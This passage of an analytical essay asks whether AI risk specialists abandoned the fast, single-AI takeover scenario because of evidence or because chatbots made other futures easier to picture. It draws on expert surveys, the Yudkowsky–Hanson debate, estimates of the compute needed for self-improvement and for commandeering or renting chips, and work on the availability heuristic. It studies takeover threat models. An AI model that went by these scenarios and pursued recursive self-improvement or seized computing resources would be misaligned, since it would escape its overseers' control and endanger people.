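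| Median chance of machines vastly better than people within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Even odds of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

These figures come from different groups. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts also gives each respondent a random selection of the questions so that it can ask more in total. Only 299 of the 2,778 participants in 2023 answered the question about the explosion argument, so chance alone could move that result by about six percentage points in either direction.

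A change of a few points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a collapse in belief would probably have been visible. AI Impacts did record large changes in other opinions. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI even odds moved 13 years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also reports this shift. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner and worried more about its safety, but their views on how abruptly it would transform technology hardly changed.

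The most direct evidence about takeoff speed comes from another AI Impacts question. It asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate the chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years. The median answer was 10% in all three surveys. A takeoff lasting days or months would produce such machines within two years, so a respondent who gives that outcome a 10% chance cannot consistently give a fast takeoff a higher one. The typical machine-learning researcher apparently did not expect a fast takeoff in 2016 or later, so there was little belief in one that could decline.

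The explosion question is a poor test of the whole older scenario because it covers only one of the scenario's four claims, self-improvement, and a loose version of another, speed. A feedback loop that takes up to five years can be far slower than anything Yudkowsky called a foom, and Christiano could have answered "quite likely" while still expecting a gradual takeoff. The question also leaves open whether the growth happens inside one system or across an economy of thousands of systems, and whether anyone ends up in control.

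Most respondents are also not specialists in the subject. In 2023, only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their forecasts also vary greatly with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, the date for even odds was 2047, but when it asked when they could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Comparisons between years that use the same wording are safer than any single figure.

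In 2024 AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view in its full headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that expected dates changed again, which is separate from the speed of takeoff.

### Risk specialists before ChatGPT

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020. Most worked at organisations that study AI safety or governance, including Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's, and some were independent. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

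Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The first was the one most people remember from Bostrom's book, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two were the gradual and sudden failures from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a human war that AI had made worse. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

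The five named scenarios had similar median probabilities, between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The averages for the five were between 15% and 18%, close to an equal split among the six options, though few respondents divided their answers that way. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. The middle half of the answers for the single-AI scenario ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

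Among these respondents, the single-AI scenario was no longer the standard account by 2020, but no other scenario had replaced it. The median respondent still gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, whether as one system or many. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* calls the result surprising, because its author had expected misuse and war to rank well above a speculative superintelligence. It also gives a figure missing from the published summary, a median chance of roughly 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe. A researcher who gave the median answer to both questions would put the overall chance of a catastrophe through the single-AI scenario at little more than 1%.

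Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents how their views had changed, and 69% said they had lowered their probability for the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field. This is the best single piece of evidence that specialists moved away from the scenario, and it predates ChatGPT by 27 months. It also quantifies the shift that Adamczewski and others had described.

The 69% figure is less precise than it sounds. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might only have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. The single-AI scenario's share of the total risk can also fall because people learn of other scenarios. In 2014, a researcher might have given catastrophe from AI a 10% chance and known of only one way it could happen, through a single AI. By 2020, after reading about four more ways, the researcher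 might have given catastrophe a 20% chance, half of it still from a single AI. The scenario's share would have fallen from 100% to 50%, but its probability would still be 10%. If respondents judged their own change by such shares, some of the 69% may have lost no confidence in the scenario. This is a realistic possibility because, as Clarke and colleagues noted, almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

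The scenario also combined a single system, hostile goals and a quick rise to power, so someone who had given up only one of these could truthfully report a lower probability. And respondents had to recall their earlier beliefs, a problem that surveying the same people repeatedly would have avoided. These weaknesses don't make it likely that the whole shift was an illusion, but the survey can't show how much of it was about speed and how much was about the number of AI systems.

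### Specialists after ChatGPT

Later surveys of specialists used different questions, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 10% to 12.5% reported in 2020. The survey with the most similar group of respondents dates from February 2026, when 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave their views before a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. This is well above the 2020 figures, but critics objected that the meeting's organisers had invited mostly people from one intellectual circle.

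These leaders most wanted more effort to go into preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI, which 73% of them favored. On average they leaned slightly toward less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Nearly all of that lean came from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032, while those who expected it earlier leaned toward more effort. The average does not necessarily mean that the older scenario has declined further, because the question was about where additional effort should go, and a person can think misaligned AI the greatest danger while believing that enough people already work on it. "Misaligned AI takeover" also covers a takeover by one system or by thousands, at any speed.

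Many AI experts outside the specialist group barely know the arguments that the specialists were revising. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 9% of them safety researchers. Of these respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Bostrom's scenario relies heavily on this idea. Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and that those who knew less about safety research tended toward the first view. Field did not ask about takeoff speed or the number of systems. One respondent volunteered that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI instead of slow harms that accumulate.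 Kasirzadeh had made a similar argument about accumulating harms.

Meanwhile, self-improvement came back into discussion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

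The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually needs no human help, without saying how long it would take, so these numbers don't mean that 20 researchers expected a foom. One researcher at a leading AI company complained that people imagine self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day, when it is already happening gradually. The lone winner was the part of the older scenario that came up least. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, and one participant feared that whoever automated AI research first would permanently control the future of AI. Participants usually pictured the winner as a company or a country, without suggesting that the AI itself would take over.

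Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and 25 agreed to talk. The sample leaned toward people who cared about the subject. The totals are less informative than the contrast between researchers at the leading companies and academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and regularly discussed its consequences at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One participant said that an academic who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

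*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger group of experts, and the great majority of their forecasts also fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. This disagreement is about when superintelligence will arrive, however, and someone who expects it in 2060 can still expect a takeoff that lasts only a week.

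By 2026, prominent AI researchers were taking the intelligence explosion seriously, after the idea had spent decades at the edge of the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their involvement shows that interest has not steadily declined in every part of the older scenario.

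Experts still disagree about whether control of AI will be concentrated or widely spread. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that foreign policy experts disagreed widely about how the most advanced AI would be distributed among countries and companies by 2035. Even if they had agreed that one country or company would dominate, that would not mean they expected a singleton AI.

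### What a count of words could show

Another way to trace the change would be to count how often specialists used words such as "foom", "singleton" and "multipolar" each year in dated forum posts and papers. The count could show, more reliably than people's memories, when they stopped writing about an idea and whether that happened before or after ChatGPT.

Raw counts of mentions would be misleading, though, because the forums have grown. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 500 posts mention "foom" one year, and 100 of 5,000 do ten years later. Mentions have doubled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 2%. This could happen even if the original writers were as interested in the idea as ever, as long as newcomers mostly wrote about other things. Only a count that followed the same authors over time could show whether they had lost interest.

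Changes in vocabulary also make word searches unreliable. "Foom" became popular in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, but the researchers who revived the subject in 2026 wrote about automating AI R&D. A search for "foom" would miss their work, and it would count Hanson's attacks on the idea along with Yudkowsky's defenses of it. A search for "singleton" would be even less reliable, because programmers use the word for a common way of organising code. "Multipolar" has a similar problem, since writers on foreign policy use it for a world with several great powers.

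A count of journal articles would also leave out most of the writing in which specialists changed their minds. For *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic work on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly publications in September 2024. They found 233 entries and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and articles that did not fit. That is a small literature for a debate of this size, and they noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate it. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in a chat channel.

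Sorting arguments would tell us more than counting words. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions with their premises, and labeled each premise as a claim about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Applying this method to posts that the same specialists wrote at different dates could distinguish a loss of confidence in fast takeoff from a loss of confidence in a single winner. It would still miss beliefs that people did not write down, and there could be many of these, given what Field and colleagues heard about academics' fear of ridicule.

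### What the public heard

Public discussion of AI escaping human control grew, however. Bareis and colleagues describe it as a niche debate that reached the forefront of public life in the context of ChatGPT. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco then gathered signatures for a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

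When the public was learning that AI might take over, the specialists who had worried about this longest had already spread their worries across several scenarios. The two developments can be reconciled because the public warnings were vague about how a catastrophe would happen. The Future of Life Institute wrote of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which describes many AIs rather than a singleton. The statement on extinction gave no mechanism, so people who disagreed about takeoff could all sign it.

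Bareis and colleagues, who criticize this discussion, think it draws attention away from present harms. Their evidence for its spread consists of prominent examples, which show that talk of extinction reached governments but not how much of public discussion it made up or how many people believed it. Opinion has also changed since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, including fears unrelated to takeoff.

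The public is also less likely than staff at AI companies to think that very capable AI is close. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff.

On Fridman's popular podcast, existential risk divided guests more than any other topic. Koçak and colleagues counted 106 pessimistic conclusions about it and 87 optimistic ones. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, and traced the disagreement to questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Hanson had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky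 in 2008. Yampolskiy answered, much as Bostrom had, that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

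## The case that the change followed evidence

Language models developed in a way that the fast, single-AI scenario made unlikely. They were expensive to train, nearly all of them shared one basic design, and the public could use weak ones years before anyone had strong ones. This gave specialists good reason to lower their probability of a takeover by an AI built in someone's basement. How much they should have lowered it depends on which of the scenario's four claims the evidence bears on, and on whether the pieces of evidence are independent.

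### Scoring the debate

The most detailed check of the older scenario against events is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by a blogger who writes as 1a3orn. It covers only predictions that the two men made in their debate between 2008 and 2013 and on which strong evidence had since arrived. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's view would have made the outcome more surprising to someone who held it. Hanson did slightly better overall, though 1a3orn thought a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

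Comparing how well Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted AI progress doesn't test the whole scenario. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that most critics objected to the speed he expected, while Hanson objected to the idea that the takeoff would be local. Most of their testable predictions therefore concern whether one project could pull far ahead. Several also concern speed, but hardly any concern self-improvement, and none tests whether one agent would end up in control.

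Yudkowsky clearly won his argument with Hanson about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to build a machine intelligence by entering facts by hand and letting a program reason from them. An earlier program had convinced Lenat that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and admired the size of Cyc's collection. Yudkowsky thought it was almost all fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random symbol to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic.

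Language models went far beyond Cyc without needing its facts, and Hanson had already allowed in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little content, or the wrong kind. The result bears mainly on takeoff speed. Hanson had pointed out that a sudden leap from a better design would be less plausible if knowledge mattered more than design. Cyc's failure removed one reason to believe that knowledge matters more, but it is weak evidence because typing in facts is only one way to give a machine knowledge.

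Yudkowsky also disputed Hanson's forecast that brain copies would arrive before hand-built AI, and machine learning has since advanced much further than brain copying. 1a3orn counted this as a small win for Yudkowsky, since both men had been very unsure about dates. Yudkowsky described the brain as undocumented spaghetti code that nobody had designed to be upgraded, so recursive self-improvement would have been harder to start if copied brains had come first.

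Neither result gives anyone a reason to abandon the older scenario. The reasons come from the predictions that Hanson got right.

### What one project can take from another

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff assumed that one AI system could not easily use what another had learned, even if both ran the same code. If two such systems saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. Different designs would make the problem worse, and he suspected that growing sophistication would at first make it worse still. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge, as cars did after an early period when some ran on steam. He expected sharing to become easier once developers settled on a standard design.

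Most leading AI systems came to use neural networks, and most of those use the transformer, a design in which each part of a text or image can draw on the other parts. Developers now routinely take a network trained for one purpose and build on it for another. They have reused the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, for many other tasks, and adapted language models to handle images. If two image generators began as the same model and were then trained differently, people can merge them by averaging their internal numbers. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner on this point.

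Yudkowsky expected improvements to the programs themselves to stay local for the same reason. He softened this view slightly in 2011, noting that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. By 2023, a real improvement to the transformer would have helped speech recognition, language modelling and image recognition. 1a3orn judged Hanson entirely correct on this point.

In his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky granted that very sophisticated AIs could trade algorithms, but he reasoned that such AIs could already do AI theory, by which time a takeoff should have begun. In practice, human researchers traded algorithms without needing intelligent machines, by publishing their methods and copying whatever worked.

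These two results are the debate's best evidence against a local takeoff, although they depend on developers continuing to share. By September 2021, Yudkowsky worried that they shared too much. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat with invited participants, he wished that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would let researchers hide results from most of their colleagues, because an idea known to 150 people would get out. He expected the first developer of a human-level AI to have between three months and two years before someone else built one.

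That race has far more competitors than the one he described in 2008, but it could still have a single winner if takeoff lasts only a week. The evidence that ideas spread therefore matters much less to someone who still expects a fast takeoff than to someone who no longer does.

### Computing power

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. At the end of the Jane Street debate he said that the critical event would be the first working prototype, running on a 2 GHz processor and experimenting on its own mental processes. He contrasted this with a large existing industry improving gradually as small advances leak out of particular organisations. He also scorned plans to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the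 best available neural network on it, comparing this approach to hitting the problem with a really big rock.

Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade well. In 2012 an image-recognition neural network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. 1a3orn thought its makers' most important step was writing it for graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network than before in only a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, a total increase of about 65,000 times. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found those eight years extremely surprising.

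Whether an AI improves through better algorithms or more hardware affects both how fast it could take off and whether it could do so in one place. A program that gets smarter by finding a better algorithm could do so overnight in a basement. If it needs a thousand times more hardware, it has to buy, rent or steal the machines, which takes time and is hard to hide.

Yudkowsky answered that recent results had needed so much computing power because of researchers' cognitive limitations, not because computer science required it. 1a3orn quoted this with some amusement as highly characteristic of him. Yudkowsky thereby conceded the main point about human projects, since a small team won't start a takeoff on a desktop computer if people can't find the efficient algorithms. But a large company's AI might find them once it was smarter than its makers. The record since 2012 is strong evidence about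 how people build AI, but much weaker evidence about what a very capable AI could do next.

### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

1a3orn found the remaining predictions harder to score. One concerned whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought it would, and argued that a group of people with better brains, left in a forest without what civilisation had learned, would still lose to the rest of us. Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of what humans know.

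In October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero seemed to prove Yudkowsky right. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became superhuman in three days. Its predecessor had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that players had been building up knowledge of Go for centuries and that DeepMind had made a stronger program by discarding all of it. One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple system, although Hanson's view implied that it would need components from many suppliers.

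The speed also impressed Yudkowsky. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program needing to improve itself. He admitted that he would not have predicted this and that he had lost money betting against it. He wrote that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists. Another such tool was little evidence that a small system could outdo the rest of the world at everything the economy does. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay written when GPT-4 was among the largest models, gives a further reason to discount the result. AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, trained with about 5,000 specialised chips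 and on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. According to the essay, it learned no more from each game than a human does. Go is also simple enough for a very small program to predict perfectly, so most of a human brain is of no use in playing it. The three-day result was therefore due at least as much to computing power as to design.

Yudkowsky had expected part of this reply, namely that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would struggle to learn. He wanted the claim written down so that people could watch for evidence against it. Language models provided some evidence for it. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits more authors with work on the data (18) than with work on the architecture. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players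 can't see everything their opponents do, also needed human games to get started. 1a3orn gave Hanson a fraction of a point, provided that language models turn out to be a better guide to later AI than AlphaGo Zero.

Hanson had not foreseen language models either. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and training a transformer on text is close to that. He was right that AI would have to inherit human knowledge but seems to have greatly overestimated how hard it would be to transfer. This has mixed implications for the speed of takeoff, because an AI that needs human knowledge can't start from nothing but can absorb in months what took people centuries to write. His prediction has little bearing on locality, since any well-funded project can collect the text.

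### Few insights or many

Yudkowsky thought that about ten major insights separated the AI of his day from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them really mattered. Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights, as in his account of Engelbart's team. At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to New York, which is better than other cities in thousands of little ways. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

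The number of insights needed affects how far one team can get ahead. If everything depends on a single idea, one team may be the only one to have it. Hanson asked his audience to imagine instead a team with thirty insights that its rivals lack, while the rivals have thirty that the team lacks. In that case the team's overall lead is small, and all sixty insights are leaking to the other side. Many small insights also take longer to collect than one large one, so the number needed affects the speed of takeoff too.

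Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. 1a3orn had the same impression of the field and gave the point to Hanson. But if "few insights" meant that the finished system would have a simple design, 1a3orn was inclined to give the point to Yudkowsky, because a single fairly simple network can write, translate and program.

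By 2021 Yudkowsky was relying heavily on this second reading. In the September discussion he said that reality had again turned out to be further in his direction than he had argued, because such simple designs generalised so widely and improved so fast with more computing power. In another conversation he recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars, yet they design cars anyway. 1a3orn searched the whole book for this argument and couldn't find it.

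In the book, Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would each be good at only one job, because anything able to replace a person in, say, biology research could also learn many other jobs. Language models fit this view much better than they fit the idea of an economy of specialised systems that trade with each other. Their generality is the best support they have given the older scenario, because an AI that can do most things for itself has less need of partners, which makes a local takeoff easier.

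Yudkowsky, the scenario's best-known defender, saw over a year before ChatGPT that the same finding also counts against it. If more computing power can bring a system to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, the world might have AI at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before any foom began. He said such a period had become more plausible, though he wasn't sure it would help anyone. In the same discussion he said that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and that he expected human-level AI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told the rules. If he meant that larger models of GPT-3's type would not be much more capable, he was wrong, as GPT-4 soon showed.

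Some readers doubt that anyone can score the debate. One reviewer of 1a3orn's essay commented that if people still argue over how a prediction turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time". Hanson wrote in 2008 that scoring a forecast properly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. The debate offers few of either. The complaint is fair for the questions about human knowledge and the number of insights, where the winner depends on how one reads the claims. It is weaker for the claim that AI projects would be unable to use each other's work, which was specific enough to be proved wrong.

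### Why a small secret project became less likely

This evidence counts most against the part of the older scenario in which a small team works unnoticed. Such a team would need cheap progress, knowledge that others lack, and little outside attention.

If an AI improves itself by designing a better version and then training it, every round requires a training run. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and assumed that the next level up takes ten times as many. It put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, which could together perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If one AI controlled every chip, its first step beyond human level would take about two and a half hours on the low estimate and ten days on the high one.

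No AI would control every chip. The essay's guess is that about a tenth of them might be available to rent, and that renting the whole stock would cost over $1 million an hour. With a tenth of the chips, the first step would take between one day and a hundred days. Training across data centers around the world might waste another 90% or 99% of the computing power. The low estimate also looks doubtful for the methods of the time, since GPT-4 had used about 10²⁵ operations and was still below human level in important ways.

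These numbers weaken Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a slowly improving AI might suddenly speed up by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. An AI that needed one of the world's largest supercomputers for training can't take over one a thousand times larger, because none exists, and operators closely monitor the machines that do exist.

Chip production has grown enormously since then, so the figures are out of date. The essay anticipated this growth and argued that each year of it also makes the rest of the world more capable and harder to overtake. Better software would weaken its estimate more. If an AI learned to train its successor with a thousandth of the computation, the hundred days would become less than three hours. Yudkowsky has argued that there is plenty of room for such gains, since the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics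 allow. The essay replies that a car is also very far from the speed of light, and this doesn't make it an inefficient car. It adds that evolution and human engineers both searched widely and arrived at neural networks. That is decent evidence that vastly better designs are hard for either to find, but an AI that searched better than either might still find one.

When labs share an architecture, an improvement to it is harder to keep secret for long. If a small team finds a way to improve the transformer, some of the thousands of better-funded people working on the same problem will probably find it too, or find a substitute. The team could work on a completely different design, but then it would lose the benefit of everyone else's work.

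In the basement story, the team succeeds partly because nobody else realises how close powerful AI is. Visible weaker systems end that inattention. Once companies are selling AI that can do some of a programmer's work, investors fund rivals and governments start asking questions. The people the project hopes to overpower also have capable AI of their own, as in Drexler's account.

A large project faces few of these obstacles. Hanson lists several conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while unequal resources and advantages carried over from earlier wins widen it. Expensive training makes resources more unequal. The evidence that should have made specialists doubt that a takeover could start with a small project in a basement may therefore have given them slightly more reason to fear one starting at the company with the largest data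 centers.

### Five observations or one

A person could easily overstate this evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose that each of five observations is three times as probable in a world heading for a gradual takeoff as in one heading for a fast, local takeoff: AI advanced through costly training, projects adopted the same design, improvements spread between them, the systems needed human writing, and the public had useful weaker versions for years. If the observations are independent, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and someone who began at even odds should now give the fast, local takeoff a probability of about 0.4%.

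But the observations may all follow from one fact, that scaling up training worked. This success pushed developers toward the design that scaled best, and sharing a design let improvements spread between them. Large networks need huge amounts of data, and human writing was the largest supply. Scaling is also expensive, so companies sold each model partly to pay for the next.

Suppose that scaling had a 75% chance of working in the gradual world and a 25% chance in the fast one, and that all five observations occur if it works and none do if it fails. Each observation alone is still three times as likely in the gradual world as in the fast one. But once one has occurred, the other four are certain in both worlds and add no evidence. The combined ratio is therefore also 3 to 1, and the probability of a fast, local takeoff falls only from 50% to 25%.

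The true ratio is probably somewhere in between. If each of the last four observations multiplies the ratio by 1.2 once the first is known, the total is about 6 to 1. Evidence for the fast world then reduces it. If the breadth of language models is twice as probable in that world, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

All of this assumes that the AI that takes off will resemble language models. Suppose there is an even chance that a different kind of AI comes next, and that the five observations are not evidence about whether it will come or how it would take off. If it does come, the fast scenario keeps its original probability of 50%.

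| How the five observations are related | Combined ratio | Chance of a fast, local takeoff if later AI resembles language models | The same, with an even chance of a different kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 243 to 1 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Mostly overlapping | 6 to 1 | 14% | 32% |
| All from one fact | 3 to 1 | 25% | 38% |

In the last column, the strength of the evidence hardly matters. Even 243 to 1 leaves the older scenario at 25%, the same as a single 3 to 1 observation would if later AI were certain to resemble language models. More observations of language models can't lower that figure, and only a reason to think that later AI will resemble them can. The ratios are invented, but two specialists who agree on every fact about GPT-4 could still disagree widely about the older scenario because they differ on how likely later AI is to resemble language models.

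The passage of time is also evidence. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* counts every year of smooth progress against a foom. If a foom had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years, compared with 100% if takeoff were going to be gradual. Ten years without a foom would therefore move someone who started at even odds to about 1.7 to 1 in favor of a gradual takeoff. Someone who never expected a foom before 2060 should barely change their estimate.

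### What this explanation predicts

If specialists were following the evidence, their views should have changed as results arrived, and changed more after strong results than weak ones. Much of the evidence in Hanson's favor was available by the summer of 2020, including eight years of rapidly growing training runs and the spread of the transformer. Of the risk specialists surveyed that August, 69% had already lowered their probability for the single-AI scenario, which fits this explanation. AlphaGo Zero should have pushed some of them the other way for a time after October 2017. ChatGPT's release should have made little difference to people who already knew what GPT-3 could do.

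The change should also be uneven, with specialists losing the most confidence in the small secret project and less in a fast takeoff. Their belief that a single AI could end up in control should have changed mainly because those two beliefs did, since nothing in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate tests it directly. People who abandoned the whole scenario after using a chatbot went well beyond what the evidence supported.

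Finally, if specialists changed their views because of evidence, new evidence should be able to change them back. For example, a laboratory might find a way to train leading models for a thousandth of the cost that its rivals couldn't work out, or AI might begin to speed up AI research sharply. Specialists who had stopped expecting a fast, local takeoff because training was expensive and methods were shared should then raise their estimates again, even if the chatbots they used every day seemed no different.

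## The case that the change followed the salience of chatbots

Chatbots could also have changed what specialists expect without giving them any evidence about takeoff. Anyone who talks to a language model every day can easily picture future AI as a better language model. Other kinds of AI are harder to picture, and people can mistake that difficulty for a low probability.

### Fame and frequency

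A standard psychological explanation for this kind of mistake is the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In one of their experiments, people listened to recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 others. There seemed to be more famous names because they were easier to remember.

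The heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples easy to remember. Language models are famous, but they are also the most capable existing AI, so a person who thinks of them first when asked about future AI isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Nobody can remember past examples of an AI takeoff. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge unique events by trying to imagine a story that leads to them, and call an event likely if a convincing story comes easily. They thought people would mostly consider simple stories in which few things change, and that one compelling story would make others harder to think of. They also quoted a 1962 study of flood control, in which managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. This part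 of their paper was speculation, and they didn't test it with an experiment like the one on names.

A researcher who uses a chatbot every working day, if asked to describe the most capable AI of 2040, would readily imagine a language model with a better memory and fewer mistakes. It would have a maker, a price and several competitors, run in an enormous data center, and be only somewhat better than the version before it. A gradual, multi-agent scenario requires imagining little more than this. A fast, local takeoff is harder to picture because the researcher has to imagine an unnamed program, written by an unknown team using a method nobody has discovered.

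The same psychology applies to the older scenario. Before chatbots, Bostrom's story of the seed AI was the most compelling account of AI catastrophe that many readers knew, and it may have kept them from imagining a slow decline. If chatbots replaced one salient picture with another, that alone would not show which is closer to the truth.

### From one believer to five

The availability heuristic describes one person's judgment. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained how it can spread a belief through a whole society, a process they called an availability cascade. Usually a striking event starts people talking. The talk makes some belief easier to call to mind, which makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it.

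Their example concerns an abandoned waste dump. Ames seems to believe the dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but gives them up because Ames seems convinced. Cotton would have dismissed the claim as silly, but takes it seriously after learning that two people believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without further thought. Entin then decides that so many friends can't all be wrong.

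Five people now believe the claim, but only Ames might have looked at any evidence, so their agreement supports it no more than whatever Ames knew does.

Barr and the others are trying to learn from one another. People also join a cascade to protect their reputations, by saying what they think others want to hear. A cascade can stay within a small community, whose members may end up agreeing firmly on something few of them have examined. Such agreement can collapse quickly because little information supports it.

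A cascade about AI could have begun with ChatGPT. For example, one respected researcher starts to discuss the future as a series of better language models. A second, who has no firm opinion about later AI, adopts the same assumption, and a third hears it from both. Eventually, a researcher who still takes the basement scenario seriously may prefer not to mention it.

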